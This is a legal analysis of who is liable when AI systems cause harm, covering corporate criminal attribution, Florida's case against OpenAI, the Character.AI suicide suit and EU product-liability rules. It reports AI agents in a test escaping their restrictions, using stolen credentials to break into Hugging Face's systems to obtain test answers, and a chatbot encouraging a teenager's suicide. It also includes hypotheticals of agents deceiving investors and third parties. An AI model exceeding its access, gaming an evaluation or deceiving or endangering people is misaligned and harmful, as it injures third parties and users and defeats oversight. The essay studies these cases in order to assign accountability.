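Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have let Quoine undo the trades. He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew what was going on would have thought. Such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong, as Boonen did when he woke up. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", Mance wrote, and people who use them do not agree to be bound by every malfunction.

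### What is left of the rule for a trained model

Both courts stressed that B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning it always produced the same output from the same input. The trial judge expected the law to develop further for artificial intelligence that "could therefore be said to have a mind of its own". SCL's *Explainable machine learning* likewise suggests that looking to the programmer may not be appropriate when a decision comes from machine learning.

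Whether a person wrote the answer is a better dividing line than whether the program is deterministic. An engineer can often set up a language model to give the same answer to the same prompt every time, even though nobody wrote that answer. Boonen typed the number ten into his program, so it made sense to ask him why. If an AI agent had arrived at ten after training on millions of past trades, its engineers might have been as surprised as Quoine. They could explain why they chose the training data and the reward, but not why the agent priced an ether at ten bitcoins on 19 April.

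Two parts of the appeal judgment still apply to a trained model. Knowledge of a *type* of mistake is enough, so a developer who saw in testing that its agent made money from other traders' typing errors, and released it for that reason, could hardly claim to have known nothing. Knowledge acquired while the system is running also counts, which would cover a company that learns of the mistakes from its agent's logs and leaves it on, much like the user who discovers that his agent is running a pyramid scheme and keeps the profits. But if nobody at the company noticed anything, the company has no knowledge under the majority's approach.

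Mance's test would solve that problem, since it doesn't require anyone to have known anything at the time. It suits a dispute in which the defendant risks only having to return a windfall. It would be a poor basis for a conviction, because a criminal court should not punish people for what they would have known if they had been awake.

In a 2018 patent case that the Singapore judges quoted, Lord Briggs of the UK Supreme Court wrote that courts are used to identifying the governing mind of a company and "will no doubt be able to do the same for robots". The rules for companies don't justify much confidence, because under nearly all of them a court begins by looking for a human.

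### The directing mind

The traditional English rule counts only the knowledge of a company's "directing mind", its board and perhaps a few other very senior people. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), a shopper could not buy washing powder at the price on the poster because an assistant had filled the shelf with full-price packets and the store manager had not checked. Tesco had a defence if the offence was the fault of "another person" and the company itself had taken proper care. The House of Lords held that the store manager was another person because he was one of several hundred managers who carried out company policy but did not set it.

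If a supermarket manager does not count as Tesco, a software agent certainly does not count as the company that uses it. A prosecutor would have to show that the board, or someone close to it, had the necessary knowledge. A board that hands a task to an AI system and never checks the results will usually know nothing incriminating.

*Meridian Global Funds v Securities Commission* (1995) is more flexible. The chief investment officer of a fund manager used its money to buy a large stake in a New Zealand company without telling the fund manager's board. New Zealand law required investors to disclose such a stake as soon as they knew, or ought to have known, of it. The Privy Council, a court in London that hears appeals from some Commonwealth countries, held that the fund manager had broken this rule. Lord Hoffmann reasoned that a court should ask whose knowledge was meant to count under the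 particular statute. Here, the knowledge of the person who bought the shares counted, because otherwise a company could avoid its duty by not telling its board.

If an AI agent had bought the stake instead, *Meridian* would still give a court some basis for holding the company liable, since a disclosure law would achieve little if automated investors could ignore it. The court might treat the record in the company's trading system as knowledge, or hold that the company ought to have known what it owned. But Lord Hoffmann was choosing between humans, one of whom knew everything. His approach helps much less with an offence such as fraud, which exists to punish dishonesty, if nobody was dishonest.

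The UK Parliament loosened the directing-mind rule in the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. A company now commits an economic crime, such as fraud or bribery, if a senior manager commits it while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. Senior managers include people who play a significant role in running a substantial part of the business, so a prosecutor no longer has to prove that someone at board level committed the crime. The Act's list of offences did not include hacking, but the government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, proposed extending the rule to all crimes.

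Neither version would make the company liable in the Law Commission's example, where its AI system misleads investors in messages that no employee reads. A senior manager must still commit the offence. If the head of investor relations had seen a few of the false messages and ignored them, he might have been reckless and the company guilty. But widening the class of senior managers would make no difference if nobody in it had seen the messages.

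### Any employee, or all of them together

American federal law goes much further down the hierarchy. In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v United States* (1909), the Supreme Court upheld a railway's conviction after its traffic managers gave a sugar company illegal discounts. It reasoned that Congress could treat the acts of a company's agents as the company's own. Federal courts now attribute to a company the crimes of any employee, however junior, who acted within the scope of his job and at least partly for the company's benefit, so the Tesco store manager would have been senior enough.

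This rule makes it easier to convict companies of crimes committed by humans, but a human must still have committed the crime. If any of OpenAI's employees had committed a crime in the course of their work in July 2026, a court could have attributed it to the company. As far as anyone knows, none of them intended to get into Hugging Face's computers.

American prosecutors have sometimes tried to prove a company's knowledge by combining what its employees knew. In *United States v Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several cheques at once, each for less than that amount. The bank was required to report such withdrawals but didn't. A federal appeals court approved a jury instruction that the bank's knowledge was the total of what its employees knew, even if no single employee knew both what the customer had done and what the law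 required. Otherwise a company could protect itself by dividing information among its employees.

Collective knowledge fits the weeks before the Hugging Face attack fairly well. Several people at OpenAI each knew some of the facts, and together they knew that agents in these tests were getting past their restrictions. But a company's collective knowledge can't include anything that no employee knew, and before the attack nobody at OpenAI knew that the agents would break into Hugging Face.

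Combining employees' intentions is even harder than combining their knowledge. If two clerks each know half of a fact, their employer may be treated as knowing all of it, but a company doesn't intend a hack if none of its hundred engineers does. The court in *Bank of New England* accepted that the bank also had to have acted wilfully, and found evidence of this in its flagrant indifference to its reporting duties. In *United States v Science Applications International* (2010), a civil fraud case, another federal appeals court refused to let the government prove a company's guilty knowledge by combining what innocent employees knew.

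Another question is whether a company knows everything its computers have recorded. If it does, OpenAI knew about the attack from the first few minutes, since investigators later recovered records of thousands of the agents' actions. But an unread log seems more like an unopened letter than a memory. Treating unread logs as knowledge would also give developers a reason to keep fewer of them.

### Australia's corporate culture rule

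Australia's federal criminal code comes closest to finding fault in the company itself. The code treats a company as having the intention, knowledge or recklessness for an offence if it expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorised or permitted the offence. A prosecutor can prove this without showing that any director knew about the particular crime. It is enough to show that the company had a culture that encouraged or tolerated the offence, or that it failed to maintain a culture of obeying the law. "Culture" includes policies, rules and ordinary practice.

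A prosecutor might be able to use this against an AI laboratory where staff routinely dismissed alerts, or where a team could expect to lose its computing budget if it delayed a test for safety reasons, but a single bad decision by the person on call would not be enough to show a culture.

Even so, the code is written for cases where an employee, agent or officer of the company carried out the physical part of the offence. A court would have to treat the AI system as a tool that an employee used, which is plausible for hacking but harder for offences that a person must commit himself. The prosecutor would also have to connect the company's culture with this type of offence, and general sloppiness about security does not obviously amount to permitting people to break into other companies' computers. Australian prosecutors have rarely used these provisions, so there is little case law on these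 questions.

### Failing to prevent a crime that nobody committed

The UK also has corporate offences that do not depend on what senior people knew. In 2010 Parliament made it an offence for a company to fail to prevent bribery, and in 2017 it did the same for failing to prevent the facilitation of tax evasion. An offence of failing to prevent fraud, which applies only to large organisations, came into force in September 2025. The company is guilty if an "associated person", such as an employee, an agent or a subsidiary, commits fraud intending to benefit the company or its customers, unless the company had reasonable procedures to prevent it.

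These offences are partly suited to AI, since they put pressure on the company to take precautions and don't require proof that anyone in charge knew what was happening. But a person associated with the company must commit the underlying offence. When the Law Commission's imaginary system misleads investors on its own, no person has committed fraud, so the company has not failed to prevent one. It is in the same position as the bus conductor in *Thornton v Mitchell*, who could not abet careless driving that had not taken place.

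Hiring an outside supplier does not change the result. A software company that runs its client's messaging system may well be an associated person, because it performs services for the client. But the supplier would still have to commit fraud, which requires a human who works there to have been dishonest.

Parliament could close this gap by adding a few words to make a company liable for failing to prevent its software from doing something that would be fraud if a person did it. A court would then need a way to decide whether what the software did was equivalent to lying.

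### When the software's words are the company's words

Many civil claims require none of this. A court can treat what the system does as the company's own act, just as it treats a letter on company notepaper as coming from the company.

In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement discounts just after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days. This was wrong, as another page of the website made clear, and the airline refused to pay. It suggested to a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. It ordered Air Canada to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages,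 plus interest and fees.

A German court took a similar approach in 2026, treating the AI-written summaries that Google shows with its search results as Google's own statements. Google can point out that other people wrote the pages it links to, but it is harder to say that about a paragraph that appears only in Google's summary.

The claim in *Moffatt* was for negligent misrepresentation, so the tribunal didn't need to ask who had built the chatbot or what they had known. It was enough that the answer was wrong, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. In a fraud prosecution, the chatbot's words would still have been the airline's, but the prosecutor would have had to prove that somebody was dishonest, and presumably nobody at the airline had wanted to cheat Moffatt out of his discount.

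This approach therefore provides the act but not the mental element, so it works for contract, negligence and rules against misleading consumers, but not for crimes of intent. Florida prosecutors investigating OpenAI face this difficulty.

### Florida's case against OpenAI

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and injured several others at Florida State University. The trial of the man accused of the shooting will not take place until June 2027, according to *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay* (Chaney, 2026).

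According to a press release by the Florida Attorney General, state prosecutors opened a criminal investigation after reading the accused man's conversations with ChatGPT. The News Service of Florida's *Florida's Attorney General wants to stop OpenAI development* (2026) describes this as the expansion of an existing inquiry into OpenAI. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* covers a separate federal claim by a woman who says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband. OpenAI has relied on the First Amendment in that case.

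On 1 June 2026 the attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed a civil suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence* reports ten claims, including gross negligence, public nuisance and strict liability. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing that it was dangerous. It covers much more than the shooting, including suicides, addiction among children and the collection of children's data. One sentence alleges that "mass shooters have been aided and abetted in deadly rampages" but does not say by whom.

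Reports of the suit describe OpenAI's alleged state of mind in two ways. Florida Phoenix's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026) summarises the state's argument as a claim that OpenAI *should* have known what damage its chatbot would do. Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026) reports a claim that the company *knowingly* released ChatGPT while concealing serious risks. The weaker allegation, that OpenAI should have known, is enough for negligence but not for most serious crimes.

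The parties spent the summer arguing over whether the case belonged in state court or, as OpenAI wanted, federal court. *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that Florida called OpenAI's arguments "frivolous" and "preposterous". A federal judge sent the case back to state court in September, according to *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026).

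On 28 September Uthmeier asked that court for a temporary injunction, which would apply while the case continues. It would stop OpenAI developing new models without independent safety guardrails and keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT. Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, adds that it would also restrict the chatbot's use of first-person language and its attempts to prolong conversations. The motion cites the Hugging Face attack and several other incidents involving OpenAI's agents. It also cites the company's own calls to slow AI development: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast."

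In a brief response, an OpenAI spokesperson said that safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves" and that state policies should apply to the whole industry, not just one company (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). When Uthmeier filed the motion, prosecutors had still not announced any charges against OpenAI.

The request seems much too broad for a case about what ChatGPT told people in Florida. Agents that escape from a hacking test have little to do with whether OpenAI misled parents, though they may be a good reason to regulate AI laboratories.

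### What a prosecutor would have to prove

In most of the cases so far, software caused the harm and the question was which human to blame. In the Florida case, a human is accused of the murders and the software allegedly helped him. If a jury convicts him, there will be a principal offender and a crime to abet, so the *Thornton v Mitchell* problem will not arise, but the helper's state of mind will still be a difficulty.

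To convict OpenAI of aiding and abetting, a prosecutor would have to prove that it did something to help and intended the crime to take place. ChatGPT's answers could probably count as OpenAI's act, on the reasoning in *Moffatt*. To prove intent, the prosecutor would need a human at OpenAI who knew what this user was planning and wanted him to succeed. Such a person is very unlikely to exist.

General knowledge that some customers are dangerous would not be enough. In *Twitter v Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in a terrorist attack sued several social media companies for aiding and abetting the Islamic State. The companies knew that the group's supporters used their platforms, but the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim, largely because the companies had treated those supporters like other users and had no particular connection with the attack. This was a civil case,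 where one would expect liability to be easier to establish than in a prosecution. A prosecutor could reply that a chatbot is different because it composes an answer for one particular person. That is a real difference in what the software does, but it isn't evidence of what OpenAI's staff knew.

The best American precedent for the prosecution is *Rice v Paladin Enterprises* (1997). A contract killer had murdered three people after reading a manual called *Hit Man*, and a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment did not prevent the victims' families from suing the publisher for aiding and abetting. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of that ruling, that it intended criminals to use the book. OpenAI is not going to make a similar concession, so the prosecution would need a lot of evidence of intent.

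The complaint focuses on Altman, alleging that he personally chose which ChatGPT features went into production and disregarded the risk to human life. This would satisfy even the strict rule in *Tesco v Nattrass*, since a chief executive's knowledge is clearly the company's. But it does not solve the problem for prosecutors, because the complaint alleges that Altman knew ChatGPT was dangerous in general, not that he knew a particular student was planning a shooting.

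Suppose instead that OpenAI's monitoring had flagged the conversations, and that an employee had read them and done nothing. American law would attribute the employee's knowledge to the company. But the employee would still not have *intended* anyone to die, so aiding and abetting would remain a bad fit. A manslaughter charge would be more realistic, because Florida's version includes killing by "culpable negligence", which requires much more serious carelessness than a civil claim does but no intention to kill.

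OpenAI would answer that the gunman's own free choice caused the deaths, which is a good defence but can fail. In 2024 Michigan juries convicted James and Jennifer Crumbley of involuntary manslaughter after their teenage son killed four students at his school. The parents had bought him the gun, and the school had shown them his violent drawings on the morning of the shooting. Like the dog owner in *People v Knoller*, they had been warned about a particular danger that they were responsible for controlling. A prosecutor would need similar evidence against OpenAI, and a chat log that no human had read would not provide it.

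Uthmeier seems to want a law that would make this easier. *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (News Service of Florida, 2026) reports that he will push for criminal penalties for technology companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes. The law's effect would depend on whose state of mind it required. If the company had to knowingly help a criminal, the law would add little to the existing offence. But if the product's answers only had to be useful to a criminal, a company could be guilty because its chatbot explained how to load a rifle to a criminal who said he was going hunting. A better version would require the company to have been reckless about its safeguards, as Hawley and Murphy's bill might do for AI agents.

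### Diamantis's employed algorithms

In *Employed Algorithms* (2023), the American law professor Mihailis Diamantis proposes a more general solution, which is for the law to treat some algorithms as a company's employees. An algorithm would qualify if the company had substantial control over it and benefited substantially from it. If it then caused harm, the company would be liable as if a human employee had done the same thing. The proposal resembles Huberman's on vicarious liability in tort, but also covers crimes.

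His main argument is that a company should not be able to reduce its liability by replacing people with software. Under *New York Central*, a company is criminally responsible if a junior trader manipulates the market to increase the company's profits. If the company replaces the trader with a program that learns to do the same thing, it still gets the profits, but there is no longer a trader whose crime can be attributed to it.

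Diamantis's proposal treats the algorithm as an employee but does not supply the intention that many crimes require. *New York Central* attributes an employee's *crime* to the company, so the employee must first have committed one. A human trader who moved the market by accident would not have committed a crime of intent, and software without any legally recognised intention never could. An earlier article by Diamantis, *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), offers an answer. It draws on philosophers who think that a notebook can be part of a forgetful man's mind, and argues that algorithms can be part of a company's. The proposal depends on that argument, but once a court accepts that an algorithm can supply the company's intention, it hardly matters whether the algorithm is also an employee.

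The employment rules could also have odd results. OpenAI ran the test for its own benefit and controlled the agents that attacked Hugging Face. But the agents were trying to get the test's answers, and cheating would have made the results useless. A human who burgled another company to cheat on his employer's aptitude test would not obviously be acting for his employer's benefit. OpenAI might therefore escape liability under the *New York Central* rule because its agents' misconduct would have defeated the purpose of its test.

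### Gervais and Nay's test of intent

Daniel Gervais and John Nay address the missing intention directly by proposing a functional test. A court would look at how an AI system behaves, without having to decide whether it has a mind.

Juries can't see into human minds, so they usually infer intention from conduct. If a man tries three doors, breaks a window and climbs in, a jury doesn't need a theory of consciousness to conclude that he meant to enter the house. A court could similarly ask whether software took steps that made sense only as a way of reaching the result in question, whether it tried another route when the first was blocked, and whether it hid what it was doing.

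Software would be easier to judge than a person in one respect. If the developer has kept the model and the records, an expert can rerun the model hundreds of times with small changes to the situation, which a court can't do with a burglar. If the agents stop attacking other companies once the answers are available elsewhere, they were probably attacking to get the answers.

The functional test would give different results in the two OpenAI cases. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used stolen credentials, kept going for days and worked towards getting in, so under the test they intended to enter its systems. Intent would be harder to show for ChatGPT, because answering a question about a gun does not show that a chatbot was aiming at a murder, any more than it would for a shop assistant. The prosecution would need further evidence, such as answers that steered the user towards violence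 after he had revealed his plan.

But criminal law also uses intention to pick out those who deserve punishment, and a functional test doesn't help with that. Suppose a developer takes every precaution anyone could think of, and its model still hacks a hospital. The model's behaviour may be as purposeful as a burglar's. If the court attributes that purpose to the company, it will convict the company of intentional hacking even though everyone who worked there was trying to prevent hacking, which is in effect strict liability. A legislature may want strict liability, but it can enact that without making courts argue about a model's purpose.

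The functional test would be more useful inside a failure-to-prevent offence. A court could use it to decide whether a system's messages to investors amounted to deliberate deception, which it can't do under the existing offence without a human fraudster. The company would have a defence if it had reasonable procedures, so it would be punished for its own carelessness rather than for its software's intentions.

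## AI systems as defective products: Garcia v. Character Technologies and the European directive

A victim who wants compensation can sometimes avoid arguing about intention by suing over the product itself. In *Escola v Coca-Cola Bottling Co* (1944), a bottle exploded in the hand of a California waitress, who could not show what the bottler had done wrong. The court let the jury infer carelessness. Justice Roger Traynor thought she shouldn't have to prove carelessness at all, because the company was better placed to prevent such accidents and insure against them. The court adopted his view in 1963, and most American states followed.

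Traynor's reasons for product liability resemble the usual reasons for making a blameless employer pay, but an employer is liable only if an employee has committed a tort, whereas a manufacturer is liable for supplying a defective product. A court therefore doesn't have to decide whether the product itself can owe a duty. That makes product liability a promising way to deal with AI systems, if software counts as a product and a court can tell when it is defective.

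### Three kinds of defect

American law recognises three kinds of defect:

- A **manufacturing defect** is a departure from the product's intended design, such as a crack in one bottle out of a million. The company is liable however careful it was.
- A **design defect** affects every unit, because the design itself is too dangerous. The Ford Pinto's fuel tank is a famous alleged example.
- A **warning defect** is a failure to give reasonable instructions or warnings about a danger that users might not notice.

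Courts have two main tests for design defects. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits. In many states the claimant must also identify a reasonable alternative design, a safer version the company could have made at an acceptable cost. Florida's Supreme Court preferred the consumer-expectation test in *Aubin v Union Carbide* (2015) and declined to make claimants prove an alternative design.

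Both tests are awkward for AI. Ordinary consumers have only vague expectations of a chatbot, and these change every year. The risk-utility test avoids that problem, but it comes close to a test of whether the designers were careless, so "strict" liability for design is less strict than it sounds. An alternative design may be easier to find for a model than for a car, though, because it could be the same model with an age check or a filter, and the developer may already sell one.

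### What Megan Garcia alleged

Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024, at 14. She sued Character Technologies, which ran the chatbot app Character.AI, along with its two founders and Google. The *Order* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida sets out her allegations, which Judge Anne Conway had to treat as true at that stage.

Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked on the language model LaMDA at Google. They wanted to release it in 2021, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Some Google employees worried that users would read too much into the model's words, because people expect someone to be accountable for what they read. Shazeer and De Freitas left in November 2021 and launched Character.AI about a year later.

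The app offers conversations with "Characters", including fictional people, celebrities and supposed therapists. The Characters stammered, said "uhm" and displayed the dots that show someone is typing. Many insisted they were real people. Until August 2024 the app was rated suitable for children of twelve.

Sewell began using Character.AI in April 2023. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, sometimes romantically or sexually, and wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without one of them. He withdrew from his family and gave up basketball. A therapist who didn't know about the app blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took his phone away, but he found it five days later and asked the character what she would say if he could come home to her right now. The chatbot urged him to, and he killed himself moments later.

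Character Technologies and the other defendants asked Conway to dismiss the case, arguing mainly that the app was not a product and that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output.

### When is a chatbot a product?

Product liability already reaches software inside a physical product. In 2025, a Florida jury held Tesla partly liable for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot system. Character.AI, which had no physical product, argued that it provided a service. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, the company also argued that software is not a tangible good.

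Character Technologies also had precedent on its side, because American courts have generally refused to treat ideas and words as products. That rule helped to defeat claims that violent video games had led young people to kill, and that the game Dungeons & Dragons had led a young player to suicide. But in *Brookes v Lyft* (2022), a Florida judge held that Lyft's app was a product. The plaintiff had been hit by a Lyft driver and claimed that the app's design had distracted the driver, so the claim concerned how the app worked rather than any idea in it.

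Conway followed the same approach, allowing Garcia to bring product claims over the app's design but not over the ideas expressed in it. Garcia's design complaints included the lack of age checks, the lack of a way to report problems, the chatbots' human mannerisms, and users' inability to screen out indecent content. Conway accepted that the conversations themselves may have harmed Sewell, but reasoned that they were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

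This distinction is sensible for an app that delivers other people's words, but much harder to apply to a language model. A chatbot's design produces its words, whereas an e-reader only displays words that a novelist chose. If a character encourages a teenager to be sexually faithful to it, the message might be an objectionable idea or the predictable result of training a model to keep users talking. Conway's reasoning could also make almost any harmful message a design problem, since better training would have prevented most of them. A later court might sensibly separate complaints about a general tendency, such as encouraging suicidal users, from complaints about a particular opinion.

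Conway's ruling doesn't bind other courts. She noted that judges already disagreed about whether social media platforms are products. One in California had thought Facebook more like a service, while another had allowed product claims over particular features of several platforms. Shortly after her decision, Edwards, Saxon and Harmon (2025) wrote in *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* that rulings on AI applications were only starting to appear. Florida's suit against OpenAI includes a strict liability claim, so a state judge, who is free to disagree with a federal judge about Florida law, may soon have to decide whether ChatGPT is a product.

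### The free-speech defence

Conway agreed that Character Technologies could assert its users' right to receive speech, much as a beer seller had once been allowed to assert the rights of young men who wanted to buy beer. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The defendants had compared the output to video games and social media, which the First Amendment protects, but had not explained why words generated by a language model are expressive.

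She drew on an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett in *Moody v NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about social media. If a platform's owners write a program to remove posts supporting a particular view, the program carries out their choice. Barrett wondered whether this would still be true if they told an AI model to remove "hateful" posts and let it decide which ones were hateful, since perhaps no human would then have chosen to exclude anything.

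AI developers therefore face a trade-off. Because no human chose the AI's words, it is hard to prove that a company intended to help a criminal, as in Florida's investigation of OpenAI, but the company may also struggle to claim those words as its own speech.

The free-speech group FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) urged Conway to let an appeals court decide before trial whether chatbot output is speech, arguing that uncertainty would itself discourage expression. This worry is reasonable, since users also have an interest in hearing what a chatbot says, whoever composed it. But even if the output is speech, a free-speech defence would be weaker against complaints about missing age checks than against complaints about what a character said.

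### Google as component maker and accessory

Garcia argued that Google, which had not made or distributed the app, was liable as the maker of a component. Under Florida law, a component maker is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker was substantially involved in integrating it into a product and that integration made the product defective.

Garcia alleged that the underlying model had been invented and first built at Google, and that the app could not have existed without Google's specialised computing services. Conway held that these allegations were enough for the claim to continue. It would not have been enough to allege that Character Technologies had merely used similar technology that Google had made public.

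Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting, which in a civil case requires a wrong by someone else, actual knowledge of it and substantial help. She alleged that Character Technologies had committed the wrong by distributing a defective product, so she did not need to show that the chatbot had committed one. Product liability can therefore fill the gap in *Thornton v Mitchell*, at least in tort, because it makes the company that supplied the software the wrongdoer, and another company can be its accessory.

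Character Technologies could be liable without knowing of the defect, but Google, as the accessory, had to know that Character Technologies was distributing a defective product. Conway thought that Google's internal research on the dangers of its models supported an inference that it knew. She also distinguished *Twitter v Taamneh*, because Google had tailored its services to Character Technologies instead of offering the same services to everyone.

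Law professor Eric Goldman objects in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that Conway could not consider evidence of what Google did to correct the problems after 2021. His objection is a good reason to doubt that Garcia would have proved knowledge at trial. Concerns about an unreleased model at Google are not quite knowledge that another company's app was defective two years later.

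These were all rulings on a motion to dismiss, so Conway assumed Garcia's allegations were true and did not decide whether the app was defective or had caused Sewell's death. She let most of the claims continue but dismissed one, for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because the alleged conduct was directed at Sewell rather than his mother. The case settled in January 2026, before a jury heard the evidence or an appeals court reviewed the ruling.

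### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that Character.AI settled several suits over self-harm and suicide that year, including Garcia's. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026.

The lawsuits were only part of the reason Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that the chief executive blamed legal, regulatory and operational difficulties. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing that mentioned high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities".

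For people with unpaid claims, the bankruptcy matters more than the details of product law. It normally halts lawsuits against the company. According to the *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company proposed to sell its assets "free and clear" of all claims. The buyer would get the app and the models, while people the old company injured would have to seek payment from the money left in it.

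There may be little money left for ordinary claimants. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts Character.AI's debts at more than $50 million. The company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) values the winning bid for the platform at over $32 million, and Disney agreed to pay another $20 million for a licence and some other assets. Faisal (2026) reports in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* that only $24.7 million of the platform bid was cash, and that the court would consider both deals on 7 and 8 December. Secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy are paid before ordinary claimants, who usually share whatever remains.

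Claimants may have two ways around this. First, a bankruptcy sale cannot always extinguish the claims of people who had no proper notice of it. In 2016 a federal appeals court allowed some claims over faulty ignition switches against the new General Motors, even though it had bought the old company's assets free and clear of claims, because the old company had known about the switches and had not told the owners. Second, claimants can sue someone else who can pay. A bankruptcy does not normally protect other defendants, so a claim against Google as an alleged component maker could be worth more to a family than a perfect case against Character Technologies.

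In August 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion for a licence to Character Technologies' model and rehired the company's founders. Garcia alleged in her complaint that the deal left behind "a shell of a company". Product liability helps victims less if a developer can become judgment-proof while its technology and best engineers move elsewhere.

### The European directive

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which replaces a 1985 directive, settles by legislation much of what Conway had to work out from cases about video games and ride-hailing apps. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the new rules cover only products that companies first supply or bring into use after 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the old rules, but a substantial update can make an old model count as a new product and bring it under the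 new rules.

Under the directive, software is a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and an AI developer is a manufacturer. Information is not a product, so the rules don't cover the contents of an e-book. European courts may therefore face a version of Conway's problem with words a model composes. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

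Under the directive's single general test, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how people will foreseeably use the product and whether it can learn after sale. The recitals, which explain the directive's purpose, add that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. They also accept that children may use things unwisely. A warning does not make a defective product safe, according to the recitals, so a reminder under the chat box that AI can make mistakes would not be a complete defence.

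Under the old rules, a manufacturer could usually escape liability by showing that the defect had probably arisen after sale. It can no longer do so if the defect comes from software under its control, or from its failure to supply a necessary safety update. It still has a defence if the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect while the product was under its control. Member states may remove this defence for particular types of product.

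#### Help with proof

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once someone has shown that a claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also do so if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. (The recitals' example is an exploding glass bottle.)

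The most useful presumption for AI cases applies when technical complexity makes a defect, or its link to the damage, excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure. The claimant then needs to show only that the defect or the link is likely, and does not have to explain how the model works. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

These rules would change the result in the Law Commission's household robot example, because careful testing would not be a defence in itself. The family could argue that a cleaning robot that injures a child has obviously malfunctioned, and the makers would have to rebut the presumption that it was defective or show that nobody could have discovered the defect. The rules would not help a family in England, where product liability still depends on a 1987 statute based on the old directive.

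#### People, not companies

Only human beings can claim under the directive. They can recover for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, so a case like Garcia's would qualify if the family could prove that the product was defective and caused the harm. They can also recover for damage to property, unless they used it only for work, and for the loss or corruption of data that they did not use for work. Purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination are not grounds for a claim on their own.

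These limits leave out many of the people AI agents might harm. The tenant who lost his job because a rent-collection agent lied to his boss would recover nothing under the directive, unless he also became ill. The man whose agent committed him to a sponsorship in Davos would recover nothing either. They would have to rely on contract, negligence or some other national law.

### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill that U.S. Senators Richard Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would create a federal product liability claim for AI systems. It would settle Conway's first question by treating every AI system as a product.

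A developer would be liable for failing to take reasonable care over design or warnings, for breaking an express promise about the system, or for distributing it in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition. To show that a design was careless, the claimant would normally have to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". The definition of design includes training data, testing and unexpected skills or behaviour, so an ability the developer never planned would still count as part of the design.

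The bill is less clear about strict liability. A developer would be liable for a defective condition even if it had taken all possible care, but the bill doesn't say what makes a condition defective. The requirement to prove an alternative design refers only to claims about careless design. A claimant could therefore try to avoid that requirement by calling the same problem a defective condition, and the courts would have to decide whether Congress meant to allow this.

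A deployer would generally be liable only if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. But if the developer were insolvent or beyond the reach of American courts, the deployer could be held liable in its place. This would help someone harmed by a small company's service built on a foreign model. It would not have solved the problem at Character.AI, which was both developer and deployer.

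| | European directive | AI LEAD Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | Individuals | Individuals and attorneys general |
| Financial loss on its own | No | Yes |
| Damage to reputation | No | Yes |
| Main test of design | Safety the public is entitled to expect | Reasonable care and, usually, a reasonable alternative |
| Proof of a complex defect | Court may have to presume it | Court may infer it from the circumstances |
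| If the developer cannot pay | Other liable suppliers, or a national compensation scheme if there is one | The deployer |

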